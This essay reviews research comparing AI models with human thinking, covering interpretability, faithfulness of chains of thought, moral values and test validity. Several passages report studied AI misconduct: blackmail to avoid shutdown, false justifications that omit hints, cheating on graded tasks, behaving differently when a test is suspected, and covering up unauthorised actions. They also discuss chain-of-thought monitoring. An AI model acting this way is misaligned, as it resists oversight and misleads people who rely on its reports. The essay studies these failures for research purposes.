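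To describe the strategies behind the scores, the researchers then fitted a model with four quantities, for memory, strategy, bias in choosing, and awareness of which buttons were unavailable. When the AI models reasoned longer, their fitted values moved closer to people's, especially for drawing conclusions. This similarity is more informative than similar win rates, because players can win equally often while weighing the evidence differently.

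This still doesn't show that people and AI systems follow the same procedure. A person might forget an early result, while an AI system might have the result in its text but give it too little weight. Both could look like poor memory in the fitted model. Showing both players a complete record of past results just before they answer could help tell the two apart. It should help the person who forgot, but it might do little for an AI system that already had the record and failed to use it.

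## Do the mechanisms inside AI models resemble human thought?

Researchers can study an AI model's internal computations as well as its answers, errors and token counts. They can record every number the model computes and change any of them, which nobody can do with a living brain.

### Reading activity and switching parts off

One approach is to look for information in the model's activity. For example, researchers might give a model thousands of sentences, record the numbers in one of its layers, and train a small program to tell from those numbers whether each sentence is about the past or the future. If the program succeeds, the layer contains information about time. But the model may never use that information, just as a car's speedometer tracks its speed but disconnecting it doesn't slow the car down.

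To find out what the model uses to produce an answer, researchers have to change something inside it. They can switch off a part of the model (ablation) or replace that part's activity with activity from another input (patching). If they change only that part and the answer changes, the part must have contributed to the answer. Studdiford and Lupyan switched off content-sensitive attention heads in a model, and its answers became less like people's.

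Interfering with a model can also mislead researchers. Switching off a part may have little effect because another part does the same job. A large effect may only mean that the part supports everything the model does, just as a car needs its fuel pump to turn a corner even though the pump doesn't steer. Researchers therefore compare the damage with the effect of switching off the same number of randomly chosen parts.

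### Heads that resemble brain signals

Researchers often take a match between a model's activity and brain activity as a sign that the two perform similar computations. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the parts of a model that match the brain are also the parts that solve the problem.

They used recordings from an earlier experiment with 25 adults. Participants saw seven icons in one of eight patterns, such as AAABAAA, and chose the icon that came next, in this case B. An eye tracker recorded where they looked, and electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (EEG). The models did the same task with words or symbols. For example, the answer after "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" would be "risk".

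The researchers then gave every attention head in each model two scores. For the brain score, they checked whether patterns that produced similar frontal brain signals in people also produced similar output from the head. For the patching score, they scrambled the prompt to remove the pattern, restored the head's usual output, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. If the most brain-like heads also contributed most to the right answer, the two scores would rise together. Across 17 models, the correlation between them averaged 0.017, which is close to zero.

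A further score measured how well a head represented the abstract pattern, whether the prompt used English words, German words or symbols. The researchers switched off heads in order of each score and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from switching off random heads:

| Heads switched off first | Largest extra loss of accuracy | Share of heads off at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Highest patching score | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
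| Best at representing the pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Most like the brain signals | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

In Llama-3.1-70B, switching off 125 of the 5,120 attention heads, chosen by patching score, cut accuracy from 71.5 percent to below the chance level of 25 percent. The researchers chose these heads for their effect on the answer, so they were expected to matter most. Random heads are a fairer comparison for the brain-like heads. In 15 of the 17 models, switching off brain-like heads did more damage than switching off random ones, so the brain-like heads contributed something, but much less than their resemblance to the brain might suggest.

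Some brain-like heads attended mainly to the symbol that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. People tended to look there too. Yet when the researchers switched off the 800 heads in Llama that best fit this description, the model still got 63.5 percent right, while switching off 800 random heads typically left it below 50 percent. In five of the eight patterns, that symbol is also the answer, so people may have looked at it because it was unusual or because they were about to choose it. Either way, a model can attend to the same place as a person and make little use of what is there.

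Other heads attended to repeated symbols. Switching off 130 of them lowered Llama's accuracy by 5.5 points, but a program could still identify the pattern every time from the activity of later heads. Reading that activity alone would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

None of this establishes that people and models solve the puzzle differently. The brain signals came from moments when people's eyes rested on the icons, so they may reflect looking, attention and difficulty as well as reasoning. The eight patterns also make only 28 pairs, so with thousands of heads to compare, some will match the brain signals by luck. Pinier and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the parts of models that responded most to language mattered for performance and resembled the brain more than random parts did. A match with the brain may therefore be a better guide to how models handle language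 than to how they complete abstract patterns.

### Symbols inside the numbers

Cognitive scientists have long modeled thought as the manipulation of symbols, such as the words in a sentence or the terms in a logical formula. A language model stores information as vectors, long lists of numbers with no visible structure. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) examines whether these vectors still contain symbolic structure.

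A simple way to represent a sentence would be to add up the vectors for its words. But addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector. The model needs a way to record which word plays which role. In 1990, Paul Smolensky, one of McCoy's coauthors, proposed multiplying each element by a vector that stands for its role and then adding the results. In a very simple version, the letters A, B and C are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the role "first" is [1, 0], and the role "second" is [0, 1]:

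> CA = 3 × [1, 0] + 1 × [0, 1] = [3, 1]
>
> AC = 1 × [1, 0] + 3 × [0, 1] = [1, 3]

The letters are the same, but the vectors differ, and it is easy to recover which letter came first. In a real model, the vectors have thousands of numbers, and the whole arrangement may be stretched and rotated, so a person reading them would see no pattern.

To test whether networks store information this way, the researchers fitted such a formula to a network's vectors. They then replaced the network's own vector with the formula's and checked whether the network still produced the right output. Small networks that had learned to reverse lists of letters did so at least 99.98 percent of the time, provided the formula recorded each letter's position from both ends of the list. A formula that ignored position did badly on these networks but worked well on networks that had learned to put letters in alphabetical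 order, a task in which the original order doesn't matter.

The researchers also found this structure in seven language models. They studied GPT-OSS-20b most closely, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. According to The Insider's *Нейросети сами научились определять роли членов предложения для «понимания» текста*, a Russian news report on the study, substituting the formula's vectors changed the model's performance by at most 2.36 percent, the figure for arithmetic.

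The researchers also used the formula to edit what a model had read. After the model read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the doctor's role to the lawyer's, and the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The Insider reports that such edits worked about 90 percent of the time. This is evidence that the structure causes the behavior, because when the researchers changed the structure, the behavior changed as they had predicted.

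McCoy compared the way language models grasp symbolic structure to a pointillist painting, according to Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026). Up close, the painting is only dots, but from further away a pattern emerges.

The study describes how models store structure, but not how they build it or what procedure they then follow. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes one such procedure. Suppose a model must continue the pattern "sun tea sun, map fox". Attention heads in the early layers turn the words into variables, A B A and then A B, based on which words repeat. Heads in the middle layers predict that the next variable is A. Later heads retrieve the word that A now stands for, "map".

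A person might well solve the puzzle in the same way. But models do not always use such tidy procedures. In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng (2026) found that models learning multiplication learned easy shortcuts first and more complicated ones later, but never the general method.

It is also uncertain how far people's own thinking is symbolic. Many researchers took people's ability to learn quickly and combine familiar ideas in new ways as evidence that the mind works with symbols. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that this evidence is weaker now that neural networks can do the same things. The networks may be able to do them because they have developed symbolic structure, though, if McCoy and his coauthors are right. They think brains could work similarly, but say it would take studies of brain activity to find out.

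### Human logic and the brain's language areas

Reasoning models write out their steps in words, and many philosophers and linguists have thought that people also do their complex thinking in language. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is true of logical reasoning in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*.

They first scanned the brains of healthy adults during several reasoning tasks. In one, people saw a list of numbers change, such as 5 7 becoming 7 5 7, and had to work out the rule. In another, they judged arguments of similar length but different difficulty. An easy argument was that if the block is large then it isn't yellow, and it is large, so it isn't yellow. A harder one was that if the block is large then it isn't yellow, and it is yellow, so it isn't large.

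The brain's language areas were active while people read the arguments, as they would be for any sentences, but they were not significantly more active when the logic was harder. They should have been if people did the logic in language. These areas were slightly more active when people found a rule for the numbers than when they applied a known rule, but this difference was less than a quarter as large as the difference between reading sentences and reading lists of made-up words. Finding rules mainly engaged a network that people use for many demanding tasks, while the harder arguments engaged other areas.

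Brain scans only measure activity. Researchers cannot permanently switch off a person's language areas, but strokes and infections sometimes damage them badly. Kean and her coauthors tested two people, S.A. and G.S., whose brain damage had left them with severe aphasia, a loss of language. Both had great difficulty working out who did what to whom in sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet S.A. found 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, which was comparable to healthy people's results. On puzzles with geometric patterns, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, well above average for their ages.

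This is strong evidence that an adult can reason logically without working language areas, although it comes from only two people. Because they could not attempt the verbal arguments, the evidence that deduction survives such damage comes from the pattern puzzles, which require finding rules as well as deduction. Language may still help children learn to reason.

A chain of thought therefore seems closer to working notes than to the medium in which people do logic. Kean and colleagues accept that people use words, digits and diagrams to hold partial results, much as a chain of thought does.

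Researchers could look for a similar division of labor in a model by switching off the parts that respond most to language and then testing it on number lists. If the model could no longer follow sentences but still found the rules behind the lists, it would resemble the brain in a way that researchers could not detect from its ordinary answers.

### Do models' explanations match what they did?

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, added 36 and 59. It used two routes in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out the last digit, which has to be 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, only 95 fits. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, it described adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens, as children learn to do at school.

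The explanation was a correct way to add the numbers but an unfaithful account of how the model had added them. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from texts that people wrote, and had learned to do addition separately. It gave the explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer. A chain of thought, by contrast, comes before the answer. If a model wrote out the carrying and then relied on it to reach the answer, almost the same explanation would be faithful.

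Anthropic researchers tested whether chains of thought are faithful in April 2025 by slipping hints into test questions. If a hint changed a model's answer, the model must have used it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often wrote false justifications and left out the hint.

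These figures probably understate how faithful the written steps are. In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the steps without appearing in them. If a hint points to answer C, for example, the model may look for reasons to favor C, write them down and rely on them. The steps then omit an important influence, the hint, but the reasons they give did help produce the answer. Exame reports that, for some models, other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that the hint test had rejected.

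A chain of thought can also reveal things that the answer does not. Exame describes a November 2026 study in which OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. Depending on the model, they did so in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the episodes examined from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These figures count only written suspicions, so they may miss cases where a model picked up signs of a test but didn't mention them.

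A model's chain of thought can help people catch misbehavior even if it is an incomplete record of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that reading it can be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and answers, but that changes in training could undermine this. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report the UK AI Security Institute's finding that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Extra training may partly reverse the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), such training made chains of thought more useful for predicting what models would do and increased the share of reasoning that affected the output.

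### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four pairs of stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

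Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behavior using common beliefs about why people do things. In some of their experiments, outsiders who only heard about the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants. Similarly, the model in the addition example described the method anyone would expect.

The parallel is weaker for chains of thought. The shoppers explained a choice they had already made, so their explanations could not have affected it. Each step in a chain of thought can affect later steps, even when the chain leaves out a hint that also influenced the answer. People's reports are more reliable for some kinds of thinking than others. Someone who has just added 36 and 59 on paper can usually say whether they carried a 1.

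Many people also give unfaithful explanations of their own reasoning, so an unfaithful explanation does not prove that a model has not reasoned. But this shared fault is not evidence that people and models think alike, and a doctor who wants to know why a model recommended a treatment still cannot rely on the model's explanation.

Nisbett and Wilson had arranged the stockings themselves, so they could tell that the shoppers were wrong. Researchers can take this approach further with a model by inserting a "thought" directly into its activity. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 on experiments that do this to test whether models can introspect. If a model could name the inserted thought before it had influenced anything the model wrote, the model could not have worked it out by reading its own text, and its report would be evidence of some access to its own internal activity.

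## Do AI systems share human values and moral reasoning?

A model may not have reached an answer the way it says it did, or act on the moral opinions it expresses. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests from 2025 in which AI models handled email for a fictional organization. In one, a model learned that an employee was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail. They often wrote beforehand that this was ethically doubtful, but did it anyway because a shutdown would stop them from pursuing their goal.

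These models could recognize a moral problem, but recognizing it did not determine how they acted. A system can give the same moral verdicts as people for reasons that people would not accept. Even if its verdicts match and its reasons are acceptable, it may not act on them. Researchers therefore have to test verdicts, reasons and actions separately. They also have to decide what the system's values should match.

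### What should an AI system's values match?

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, distinguishes several possible targets. Suppose a woman who has been sleeping badly asks an AI assistant to put on something to watch. What the assistant should do depends on the target:

| Target | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Her instructions | Plays any video at all |
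| Her intentions | Plays a show she is likely to enjoy |
| Her revealed preferences | Plays four episodes in a row, because that is what she usually watches |
| Her considered judgment | Plays one episode, because that is what she would choose if she thought about the next morning |
| Agreed norms | Does what people have agreed a good assistant should do, perhaps suggesting that she stop after one episode but leaving the choice to her |

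Few researchers want AI systems to take instructions extremely literally. Aligning them with what people intend is better, but people can intend foolish or harmful things, and nobody has intentions for every situation a system may face.

Developers rely heavily on preferences, which they can collect from clicks and ratings. But *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that someone may click on a link without benefiting from it or valuing it on reflection. Preferences can also adapt to circumstances, as when someone who was never allowed to study stops wanting to. *Position* (2024) notes that people also have preferences about how others should live. Developers would therefore need a standard for filtering the preferences they observe, and they can't get it from the preferences alone.

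Gabriel prefers aligning AI with values, such as moral beliefs and principles. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition is too vague to put into practice. The paper defines values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely means to something else. A patient might choose a doctor who is honest and works nearby. The short trip only saves time, but the patient may care about honesty for its own sake. One advantage is that researchers can ask people about choices they have actually made.

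*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, proposes aligning an AI system with norms that suit its role. A general-purpose assistant would need to live up to the ideal of a good assistant, but need not copy any one person's preferences. On this view, the ratings people give a chatbot's replies during training are evidence about that ideal, so developers have good reason to ignore a rater who simply enjoys insults.

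People still have to settle the norms, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that they must do so collectively to keep some from imposing their views on others. In practice, developers write much of the content of these norms themselves. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values and behavior the company intends for Claude. Outside reviewers commented on the document, but their input falls far short of a public agreement.

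Most experiments test only whether a model's answers match what people say, so a model could do well by repeating a common prejudice.

### Do models give the same verdicts?

In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared a language model's ratings of moral scenarios with people's average ratings and found a high correlation. They and other social scientists suggested that language models might replace some human participants in psychological research. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) mention this proposal in *Which Humans?* as an example of how far claims that language models resemble people had gone.

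A high correlation can hide a lot of disagreement, though. In these invented ratings, 1 means that an act is fine and 9 means that it is very wrong:

| Act | People's average | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a pen home from work | 2 | 4 |
| Canceling on a friend at the last minute | 4 | 6 |
| Keeping a wallet found in the street | 6 | 8 |

The correlation is 1 because the model's ratings rise in step with people's. But if a rating above 5 means that an act is wrong, keeping the wallet is the only act that people rate as wrong, while the model also rates canceling on the friend as wrong. Researchers can show this disagreement, on one act in three, by also reporting how often the verdicts agree and the average gap between the ratings, which is 2 points here.

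The correlation also depends on which acts are rated. Adding murder and rescuing a child to the list would raise almost any model's correlation with people, but wouldn't show whether the model agrees with them on the harder cases in between. Averaging people's ratings can hide disagreement among them. An average of 5 could mean that everyone is unsure, or that half see nothing wrong with the act and half are appalled.

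Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, looked for systematic differences between people's and models' decisions. According to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, they gave 22 dilemmas to language models and to a representative US sample of 285 people. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the greater good. When the benefits of an act conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually favored doing nothing, and did so more strongly than people.

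This preference for inaction is called omission bias. Someone with the bias might think it worse to give a patient a harmful drug than to withhold a drug the patient needs, even if the harm is the same.

A second study, with 490 people, found the same bias. It also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" whatever the question, a bias that people did not share. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to tell a patient's partner about an infection. A model that says "no" 70 percent of the time would usually advise her to stay silent if asked "Should she tell the partner?", but to tell the partner if asked "Should she keep the secret?"

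A correlation based on only one wording of each question would not reveal this. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models also showed both biases in more naturalistic dilemmas, while the human participants showed neither. These models are now old and newer ones may do better, which is easy to check by asking each question both ways.

The altruistic answers also differed from people's, though many would welcome the difference. Because recommending a sacrifice is easier than making one, these answers are weak evidence of better values.

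### Whose values do models match?

People disagree about morality within and between countries. Atari and colleagues compared an OpenAI model, which they call GPT, with 94,278 people in 65 nations who took the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. The survey covers subjects such as religion, family, justice and trust. The researchers collected 1,000 answers from GPT to each question and kept 262 measures for the comparison.

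GPT's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group of countries that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. They were least similar to answers from people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

The researchers then calculated how well GPT's answers correlated with each country's average answers. In the 49 countries for which they had a measure of cultural distance from the United States, GPT's answers resembled people's answers less as that distance increased, with a correlation of −0.70. The resemblance was stronger in richer countries and in those where more people used the internet.

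Psychologists have often studied people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies and generalized to everyone, although these people are unusual by global standards. Language models may have a similar bias because of their training text. Almost half of the world's population had no internet access in 2023, and English is heavily overrepresented online.

Although GPT was closest to Americans, it stood apart from every human population on two of the main dimensions of variation that the researchers found in the survey. The researchers also measured resemblance with a correlation, which can miss differences in level like the one in the table of moral ratings.

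The skew extended to ways of thinking. Atari and colleagues asked GPT which two of three things go together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while shampoo is used on hair. People in WEIRD societies are more likely to pair things by category, and so was GPT. Its answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. When asked how an average person might complete the sentence "I am...", GPT favored personal traits over family ties and social roles, which is also more typical of WEIRD societies.

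Making models less Western would not necessarily make them better. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) reports that models with less WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) values were sometimes more likely to give answers that conflicted with human rights. Some agreed with discriminatory statements, such as the claim that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. The paper's goal is to find ways for models to represent more of the world's values without giving up human rights.

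These aims can conflict, and averaging does not resolve that. If people in one country rate a practice 2 out of 10 and people in another rate it 8, a model that answers 5 matches neither. It could give each country its own answer, but then it would repeat whatever prejudices are common there. A developer who wants to prevent this has to choose some norms that apply everywhere, and can't justify them by majority opinion in each country alone.

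### Can models weigh moral reasons?

A correct moral verdict can also rest on bad reasons. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and other researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

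The difference matters most when a model is given an unfamiliar case. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the authors works, gives the example of allocating organs for transplant. A model that has only learned which answers people usually approve of could keep giving those answers after a new treatment changes which patients can wait.

Haas and colleagues recommend both confirmatory and adversarial tests. A confirmatory test could check that a model responds to relevant facts, while an adversarial one might alter a famous dilemma so that the usual answer no longer makes sense. They also point out that people in different places may reasonably weigh the same considerations differently, so a model used around the world needs a standard that allows more than one acceptable answer.

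*MoReBench* (2025) is designed to score moral reasoning without requiring a particular verdict. In some of its 1,000 dilemmas, a person wants advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In others, the AI system itself has to choose, such as whether to bend reporting rules so that scarce medicine reaches sick children.

Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging the reasoning, at least 20 for each dilemma. For the unappealing meal, a criterion might be that the reasoning considers the friend's feelings or explains how to balance kindness against honesty. Each criterion is weighted by importance, and some describe faults to avoid. A language model then checks which criteria each chain of thought meets.

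Fourteen models, all now old, met an average of 81.1 percent of the criteria for avoiding harmful outcomes but only 47.9 percent of those for weighing considerations against one another. The paper's text gives lower averages, 77.5 and 41.5 percent. In a case about AI chess tutors, one model missed that students who depended on the tutors might think less independently and so do worse in upcoming tournaments.

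Part of the gap may come from the criteria themselves, because even an empty response avoids giving harmful advice, while reasoning must mention both considerations to earn credit for weighing them.

To check the criteria, the researchers had experts write high-quality reasoning for 30 of the dilemmas, and it also scored only about half, averaging 0.53 out of 1. Another group argued for the opposite conclusions and averaged 0.55, which suggests that the criteria did not favor a particular verdict. The experts' overall scores are not directly comparable with the models' scores for each type of criterion, but they give no reason to conclude that the models reasoned worse.

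Models that did well on mathematics, coding or general knowledge did not reliably do well on *MoReBench*. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, but they are imprecise because there were so few models. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same developer, perhaps because they wrote longer chains of thought and so had more chances to meet a criterion. When scores were corrected for length, the largest model came first in four of the five model families.

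The researchers also asked models to reason within particular moral theories. The models did best with Kant's ethics of duty and Bentham's utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on total happiness. They averaged about 65 percent on each of these, compared with 58 percent on Aristotle's ethics of character. The paper suggests this may be because academic writing about Kant and Bentham is more common, or because training on people's preferences indirectly favors those theories. Telling a model which moral outlook to use may therefore work better for some outlooks than for others.

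*MoReBench* scores the reasons that a model writes down, which may not be the ones that produced its verdict. For some models, the researchers could read only a summary of the chain of thought. One could test whether a written reason affects the verdict by deleting or reversing it and checking whether the verdict changes.

### Do a model's values govern what it does?

In the blackmail tests, the models' chains of thought included some of the right reasons, but the models acted against them. Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, to behave better. They tested it in situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before the extra training, it did so in 22 percent of cases.

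The researchers first trained the system on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system had the same kind of opportunity to misbehave and did not take it. The rate of misbehavior fell only to 15 percent. They then used examples in which the AI system also discussed its ethical reasons for holding back, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. With nearly three times as much of this training, it fell to about 1 percent.

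Another dataset worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In its examples, a person faced the dilemma and the AI system only gave advice. The person might, for example, have a reasonable goal but be able to reach it only by breaking rules or avoiding oversight. After training on these conversations, the model itself behaved better when it had tools and could act.

The training depended on good advice. Claude drafted the advice and then revised it to fit its constitution. Without this revision, the trained model misbehaved in 19 percent of cases, hardly better than before training.

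The model trained on advice also did better in a separate automated audit that covered many other kinds of misconduct. Training on situations close to the test did not bring this wider improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who saw only the blackmail results could easily have thought the problem was solved.

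Other experiments have found that training a model to behave well in some situations can improve its behavior in others. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for people's well-being in realistic conversations. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and flattery. Training on health conversations alone improved its behavior on other subjects.

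### Why training sometimes fails to carry over

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also notes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

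Both findings can be true, partly because they concern different kinds of training. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on good conduct in familiar situations carried over poorly, while training on well-reasoned advice carried over well.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) offer a clue to why reasons might make such a difference. They trained two copies of a model on the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux. Before this training, they had given one copy documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and given the other copy documents that attributed them to affordability. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the first copy then took more pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in areas such as art and fashion.

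The examples alone did not determine what the models learned, because many different values could explain the same choices. An AI system that declines to blackmail Kyle might be following a rule about blackmail, a rule about Kyle or a broader commitment not to coerce people. Only the broader commitment would help when the system could threaten someone in a new way. An explanation of the choice makes some of these interpretations more likely than others.

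Li and colleagues used the same method to reduce misconduct by models facing shutdown. The rate fell from 54 to 7 percent in one model and from 68 to 5 percent in another. But they studied only this type of misconduct and did not test whether the improvement would last through reinforcement learning, which might reward a model for acting differently.

What a model learns can also depend on the kind of situation it infers it is in. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes two experiments that seem to conflict. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it became immoral in general, even suggesting that a bored user try expired medications. In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on tasks that encouraged cheating. It cheated on other graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist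 plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

Training Claude on ethical advice may not change its behavior on graded work if it treats the two as different kinds of situation. Like the advice examples, the blackmail test contains an obvious moral dilemma, but a programming task that can only be passed by cheating may look to the model like a technical problem. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.

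They also found signs that Claude's values were attached to a particular role. In one test, it behaved worse when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on its constitution, it answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

A training method can improve a model's behavior in many situations that the training didn't cover and still leave serious gaps. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40 kinds of situation, and training on 5 of them also fixes 25 others, leaving 10 unfixed. Researchers who compare the model before and after training will see a large improvement, while those who investigate incidents in real use will mostly see the remaining 10. Lindsey's team often investigates such incidents, which may partly explain his gloomier assessment.

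Developers can often fix an alignment failure once they know how to measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on larger models. This approach does not help with failures that nobody has thought to test for.

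Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is surprising, because a model might be expected to behave best when it thinks someone is checking. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores can help developers choose between two models even when the measured rate of misconduct is wrong for both.

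People don't always live by their values either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) compared what Claude 3 Opus and a typical person would want if each knew more and had thought things through. He thought the choice was close and would probably pick Claude, though he remained very worried about future models. Nobody can yet test such a judgment by experiment. Comparing behavior is more practical, but Kutasov and colleagues did not give people the blackmail test. Even if they had, a person playing a company's email assistant would not face a real shutdown, and might care more about finishing the experiment than about protecting Kyle.

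## How can AI and people be compared fairly?

Even when people and an AI system take the same test, their scores may not mean the same thing. The system can score high for reasons other than having the ability the test is named after, or score low despite having it.

### When a success misleads

In 1904, a German horse called Clever Hans became famous as a thinking animal. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute tells his story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS AI conference. Hans answered questions by tapping his hooves and seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and name the composer of a piece of music. Some people suspected a hoax, but Hans could answer even when his trainer was away, and an official study concluded that his abilities were genuine.

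The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had learned to stop tapping when people's expressions changed slightly, and Pfungst himself gave the answer away even when he tried to control his expression.

An AI model can also be right for the wrong reason. The simplest such reason is contamination, which means that the test questions were in its training data. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reports a possible case in the AIME, an American mathematics competition. People scored higher on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, so the 2025 questions may have been easier, yet models scored lower on them. The 2024 questions had been online for longer and were therefore more likely to be in the training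 data. This is only a hint of contamination, because different people take the competition each year.

Models can also use shortcuts. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined a test in which the test-taker chooses which of two stories is more like a first one. In the first story, a mule thinks some pears look rotten, wants some to find out whether he is right, and can't reach them. In the correct match, a girl thinks some records look bad, wants to buy them to find out, and can't afford them. In the other story, she decides the records are probably boring only after finding she can't afford them.

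The correct story often followed the first one almost sentence by sentence, so a model could choose it without working out what caused what. The order of the answers also mattered. In data from an earlier study, GPT-4 got 16 of 18 problems right when the correct story came first, but only 11 when it came second.

One way to look for shortcuts is to give the test to a much simpler program. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, scored 79 percent on CounterBench, a test of causal reasoning. Guessing would give 50 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52 percent even when it could reason first. The random forest probably learned from examples which features of the questions go with which answers, rather than understanding causes better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Because that can be enough to score well, a high score on such questions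 is poor evidence of causal reasoning.

Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. In Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Mitchell points out that a model can beat people on a benchmark named after a general ability without beating them at that ability. A test can have construct validity for people but not for models. A medical licensing exam, for example, is designed for people who have not memorized a large part of the internet.

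### When a failure misleads

A student who knows the material can still fail an exam because of nerves. Cohen used this distinction between competence and performance to defend human rationality. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines also need it, because the two often take a test under different conditions.

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) gives an example from research by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank. Suppose researchers want to know whether a small language model has learned that "Every child has studied" is grammatical and "Every child have studied" is not. They can ask the model which sentence is better English or check which one it gives a higher probability. Hu and Frank found that the second method often gave better results. The first also requires the model to understand a question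 about grammar and reply with a number, a separate skill that a four-year-old who speaks grammatically might also lack.

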